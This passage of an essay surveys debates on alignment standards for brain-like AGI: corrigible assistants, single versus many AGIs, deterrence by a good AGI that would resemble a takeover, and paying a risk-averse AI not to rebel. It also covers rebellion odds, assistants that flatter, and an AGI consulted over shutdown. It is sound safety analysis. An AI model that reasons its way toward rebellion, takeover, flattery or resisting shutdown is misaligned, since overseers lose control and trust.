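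The autonomous role also supports a partial version of matching. Byrnes would normally leave out human drives that do nothing for safety, such as those behind love and play. But he concedes that anything missing from the values of a single AGI in charge might be missing from the future forever. An AGI with no feeling for laughter, for example, might see no reason to preserve it. Testers might therefore want such an agent to share the range of human feeling, apart from the cruel parts.

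The last option is a corrigible assistant, which helps people and lets them correct it. Its defenders can say that people would keep making the decisions, so the assistant wouldn't need an accurate idea of what the future should be like. Byrnes thinks it would be worse than an adviser and harder to build. An assistant motivated by people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even an assistant that took pride in being helpful in the ordinary sense would flatter people, because few people think it helpful to keep pressing a friend about a mistake. Besides, most owners would not ask their assistants to protect the world from rogue AI.

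Testers of an assistant would need to know that it accepts correction at every level of capability. Very strong compassion could interfere with this, because an assistant that cared intensely about everyone might overrule its owner for the general good. But it would still need some minimum level of compassion, or it would help its owner rob a stranger.

### One dominant AGI or many

Byrnes mostly expects a single superintelligence to dominate the others. If that happens, its worst behaviour under any conditions matters more than the average behaviour of agents raised on the same specification. With many AGIs of similar strength, decent ones could restrain callous ones. Whether that makes people safer depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

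If developers independently raise 101 AGIs on a specification that produces a callous agent 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is callous. If a single callous AGI can destroy everyone, raising only one AGI would have been much safer, since the risk would have been 1%. If destroying everyone takes a majority of the AGIs, the risk is practically zero. Someone who thinks defence is easier can therefore accept the matching standard, even though it allows a callous minority, while someone who thinks attack is easier has to demand a very low failure rate.

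One of Byrnes's readers suggested a compromise: a good AGI able to survive an attack and strike back would deter a bad one, as nuclear states deter each other. Byrnes replied that the good AGI would probably need to run on most of the world's computing power, defend it against hackers and armies, and replace human infrastructure with its own robots. From outside, this would look much like a takeover. People who allowed it would have to be as sure of that AGI's character as they would need to be of a dictator's.

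Competition could also make ruthless agents more common after release. Suppose 1% of a large population of AGIs are ruthless, and owners copy them 20% faster each year than the others because the ruthless ones earn more. After about 25 years, half of the population would be ruthless. This could happen without any individual agent changing, and the specification would still have met the matching standard at release. People who rely on many AGIs to check one another therefore also need rules about copying, or a specification that produces almost no ruthless agents.

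The standard also depends on how quickly AGIs become more capable. If this took decades, developers could release modestly capable ones, see what went wrong and correct the specification, so an imperfect first version might be tolerable. In Byrnes's scenario, developers might not get a chance to correct the first important mistake.

### The cost of waiting

Byrnes sees his options as limited by three sets of constraints. The technical constraint is that designers can only choose motives they know how to install. The strategic constraint is that the AGI must help end the danger from rogue superintelligence within months. An AGI that safely cured cancer would not satisfy it, because the next team's AGI would be just as dangerous. Finally, people must be willing to carry out the plan, including developers who think talk of human extinction is silly. Byrnes expects most builders of brain-like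 AGI to think this. He rates the adviser highly on willingness, since nobody would be asking it to do anything objectionable. The autonomous agent does better on the strategic constraint and worse on the technical one.

A stricter pass mark makes the technical constraint harder to meet and uses up the time that the strategic constraint allows. Suppose a careful team's specification has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which another year of work would reduce to 1%. Each month, there is also a 3% chance that a careless team will release a ruthless AGI that causes catastrophe. If the careful team waits a year, the total risk is about 31%. If it releases now and its AGI stops the careless teams, the risk is 10%. But if the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the total risk of waiting is about 7%. The two choices are equally risky when the monthly chance is about 0.8%, and nobody can estimate that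 chance so precisely.

Any team can use this argument, including teams that only think they are careful. Byrnes asks readers not to start a brain-like AGI project on the theory that they would be more responsible than others. He says many groups, from OpenAI to the chip company Groq, started with roughly that idea, and as far as he can tell the growing number of projects has only made matters worse. The argument also assumes that an early release would stop the careless teams, but an adviser could not stop them if they ignored its advice.

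A demanding test also doesn't necessarily take long to run, if training takes as little compute as Byrnes assumes. Most of the delay would come from searching for a specification that passes. Lowering the pass mark would shorten that search only by allowing the release of a specification that would have failed the stricter test.

Jilk's *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* adds dangers other than the race to the case for haste. It cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is about 1% a year, which implies a 54% chance by 2100. Jilk compares this with a 9% chance of AGI catastrophe by the same date, derived from the estimates of the Future Fund, the charitable fund whose essay prize he was entering. He concludes that a well-aligned AGI may be humanity's only hope of long-term survival, so waiting for proof of safety could be fatal. But many people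 could survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody, so the two percentages justify much less haste than Jilk's comparison suggests.

### Drives, upbringing and the human template

*Formal Raising* (2026) recounts Alan Turing's view that an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education and its other experience. Social drives belong to the initial state. Researchers who think the initial state matters more than education will want to test something different from researchers who think education matters more.

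Jilk's 2017 paper with Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly, which proposes raising an AGI in a loving family, relies on both. The four argue that human analogies are appropriate for an AGI modelled on the brain, though not for other designs. They also suggest that drives towards social interaction may be essential for intelligence to develop. If so, a team that left out social drives might never get a capable AGI, and purely ruthless AGIs would be less likely. Byrnes disagrees, and his earlier example of clever sociopaths applies here too.

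Byrnes thinks the family upbringing would probably work once the drives were in place, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical. If an AGI needed 5,000 hours of live conversation with its carers, those conversations would take 30 weeks, even if the rest of its childhood took only one week. Ten copies could each talk to a different person and then merge what they had learned, which would save time but might teach less. Teams that skipped the conversations would still have an advantage over teams that held them.

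Byrnes also expects the effects of upbringing to fade. Children often behave as their parents want until they move to a distant city and find other habits that suit them better. His starting assumption is that if an AGI spends a long time in the real world, its drives and surroundings will determine its habits, not its childhood, unless it does something irreversible first. On his view, testers most need to know an agent's long-run caring weight. If upbringing lasts, the test applies to a specification together with a childhood, and a company that changed the childhood would have to repeat the test.

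Others put more weight on care and teaching. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends parenting an AGI in a way that supports its autonomy, and discussing updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. It rejects lax parenting because an undisciplined AGI could do great damage if it controlled critical systems. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that alignment researchers should learn from the parents, grandparents and preschool teachers who raise children. By contrast, *Recreating the caring drive* proposes to reproduce the urge that makes animals look after their young, which resembles Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts. It says it is an obvious error to think that raising an AI like a child would make it friendly.

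In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a claim by Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, that an AGI that has been taught certain values and acts on them in many contexts probably holds them in every context. If Loosemore is right, tests in ordinary conditions reveal most of what we need to know, and tests that give the agent power are less important. He would consider agents like Agent C in the earlier table, which cared about others until it was completely free to harm them, unlikely. Such agents may be rare, but the power tests are meant to find them.

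Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, come closest to stating the belief behind the matching standard. They say that most humans are "arguably" benevolent enough that, given nearly unlimited power, they would probably make other people much better off materially and prevent disasters such as nuclear war. This is more plausible than it sounds, because even a tiny weight on caring about others would be enough for someone that rich, as in the earlier example of the agent with 1,000 units of food. It is less reassuring about freedom, since a ruler could feed everyone and still imprison his critics, and his subjects could not stop him.

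Proponents also have a reason to copy the way human motivation changes. People come to value whatever regularly leads to reward, so what they want keeps shifting. Hardwiring an AGI's goals would prevent this, but with the drawbacks of locked-in values described earlier. Human flexibility can keep people generous even when their beliefs change. A Christian who loses his faith often goes on helping the poor, because over the years helping has become rewarding in itself. A matching test could convince simulated agents that their religion is false and check whether they stay as generous as people do. Herd and colleagues admit that the human design has a weakness, since an agent able to edit itself might change its own motives.

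Jilk calls human-like AGI a "devil you know" strategy. We have thousands of years of experience with children and none with alien minds, so he would rather have an AGI whose faults we recognise. He doesn't expect to control its goals, any more than parents control what their children will want as adults, and he accepts that it would have to take some control over human institutions. His argument supports keeping agents close to the human range. Since he also wants the AGI to preserve humanity while holding great power, his standard must include some robustness.

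### Critics of the whole route

One reader of Jilk's essay objected that safety degrades fast as a copy of the human mind departs from the original. An AI could be very close to human, relative to all possible minds, and still be paranoid, producing delusions millions of times faster than any person. A slightly saner AI might do useful AI research but come up with an insane safety plan. A laboratory can remove an irrational employee, and people can stop a colleague from seizing power, but nobody may be able to stop the AI. This reader thinks designers would have to aim for the most rational and ethical part of the human range, and expects them to miss. Another reader proposed studying the most moral and trustworthy people and building on what they have in common. Both comments favour the exceeding standard over matching, though the first reader doubts that this approach can work at all.

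Byrnes told Jilk's readers that anyone who accepts the essay should next find out how human social instincts work, in enough detail to code them. He regards this as mostly separate from work that brings AGI closer. He thinks hurrying human-like AGI by studying how the cortex learns is mostly a bad idea, except in some closed projects by people concerned about safety.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, wants to delay building such machines. Although he imagines people feeling like proud parents at their creations' achievements, he warns that many of these beings would be unpredictable, uncontrollable and immensely powerful. On this view, even a perfect score on a robustness test would not justify release, because the test covers only what its designers foresaw. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky now also seems to favour a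 global ban on superintelligence. Byrnes would welcome a ban that worked but doesn't expect one.

### Risk-averse AI as an alternative

The commenter who defended risk-averse AI drew on a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Designers would train an AI so that extra resources soon stopped mattering much to it, and then pay it to cooperate. The AI would not have to care about people. According to the commenter, in one of the proposal's examples the price of good work falls from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

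A simple formula shows how this could work. Suppose the AI values a payment of x dollars at

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

so that even the whole universe is worth no more than 1. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, a rebellion that succeeds with probability p is worth about p. With p at 50%, a guaranteed $70 is enough to make it cooperate. At 95% it takes about $300, and at 99.99% about $921. The AI's existing wealth does not change the comparison between two gambles, because it multiplies all the differences in value by the same factor. The commenter relied on this when Byrnes suggested that an AI with a hundred secret bank accounts would ignore a small offer.

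If payment is uncertain, the limit described earlier applies again, and no sum is large enough unless the AI is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. If rebellion is certain to succeed, no payment is enough.

Byrnes raised a different objection, about the quality of the AI's work. In his toy example, described earlier, the AI could rebel, give honest advice, or flatter its makers with an appealing plan that would fail and collect $500 for it. Suppose, using invented values, that a successful rebellion is worth 1 to the AI, payment followed by destruction 0.9, and payment followed by survival 0.99. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is then worth 0.5 and flattery 0.9, so the AI will be honest only if its makers have more than a 91% chance of accepting the honest plan. If payment followed by destruction is worth only 0.2, flattery becomes unattractive, but the AI must again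 weigh honesty against rebellion. So the preference for safe money that stops the AI from rebelling also makes it willing to flatter.

The commenter answered that people could hand over the whole task, so that the AI would not need to convince anyone and honest work would almost certainly succeed. Byrnes replied that an AI free to act without human approval has no need to rebel. Such an AI might well stop other rogue AIs out of self-interest, Byrnes argued, but it would then be a rogue AI itself. The commenter conceded the flaw but maintained that cooperation could stay more attractive than rebellion as AIs became more capable. They did not settle whether people can trust an AI with such a task without giving it a safe way to escape.

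If the risk-aversion proposal worked, developers could test an AI's attitude to risk instead of its kindness, and would want that attitude to stay the same as the AI grew more capable. Social drives would then be a second safeguard. Supporters of the proposal would still have some use for a minimum level of care for people, because risk aversion gives an AI no reason to treat people well once it is free of human control.

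### Publishing a half-right specification

Other people may use a careful team's code, whatever standard that team adopts. Byrnes says that most groups working towards something like brain-like AGI, including his employer, Astera, are strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. A specification that passed an easy test could therefore spread to teams that would not test it at all.

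A reader asked Byrnes whether he would publish everything he learned about social instincts. The reader feared that someone would install the reward function carelessly, believing it was all they needed, and create a world of extreme suffering. An AGI with no interest in people might kill everyone, but one with a distorted interest in them might keep them alive and miserable, which is worse. If a programmer got the sign of s wrong in the earlier formula, r = s × a × f, the agent would be rewarded when people suffered.

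Byrnes thinks publishing would reduce this risk on balance, though he accepts that reasonable people can disagree. He expects future programmers to give AGIs motives that have some distorted relation to human values whether or not he publishes anything, so he would rather they had better tools and understood what they were doing. He also doubts that publication would make AGIs more capable, since he doesn't think intelligence depends on social instincts. But if explaining the instincts required details that would bring AGI closer, he would probably withhold them.

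A specification built to the matching standard would have to contain working code for spite, and the danger of careless reuse is a reason not to publish it. A team could use that version privately to test its theory and publish only an edited one. But someone could still reverse a sign in the edited code, so every published specification would need safeguards against simple errors. Byrnes says his plan still lacks extra protection against outcomes of vast suffering.

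### Beliefs and the standards they support

Cannell's stated goal supports the exceeding standard, though his baseline of "new humans" is lower. The table's other links between beliefs and standards are inferences.

| Belief | Who holds it | Standard it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would do good with nearly unlimited power | Herd and colleagues, who say "arguably" | Matching |
| A mind like ours is safer because we know its faults | Jilk | Matching, with some robustness |
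| Many AGIs of similar strength can restrain one another | The reader who proposed deterrence, in part | Matching, if defence is easier than attack |
| The practical goal is to equal the most altruistic people | Cannell | Exceeding |
| An AGI can do without spite and rage | Byrnes, tentatively | Exceeding |
| Small errors in copying a human mind can be disastrous | A critic of Jilk | Exceeding, if any |
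| Values taught in many contexts hold in all of them | Loosemore, according to Goertzel | Matching or exceeding, with few power tests |
| One superintelligence will probably dominate | Byrnes | Robustness |
| Virtues can survive great power, but not automatically | Byrnes | Robustness |
| Careless teams are only months behind | Byrnes, as an assumption | A less demanding version of any standard, if early release would stop them |
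| Payment can keep an AI cooperative without kindness | The commenter on Byrnes's post | Robustness of its attitude to risk |
| Autonomous human-level AI is too unpredictable to build yet | Bess | No standard is enough |
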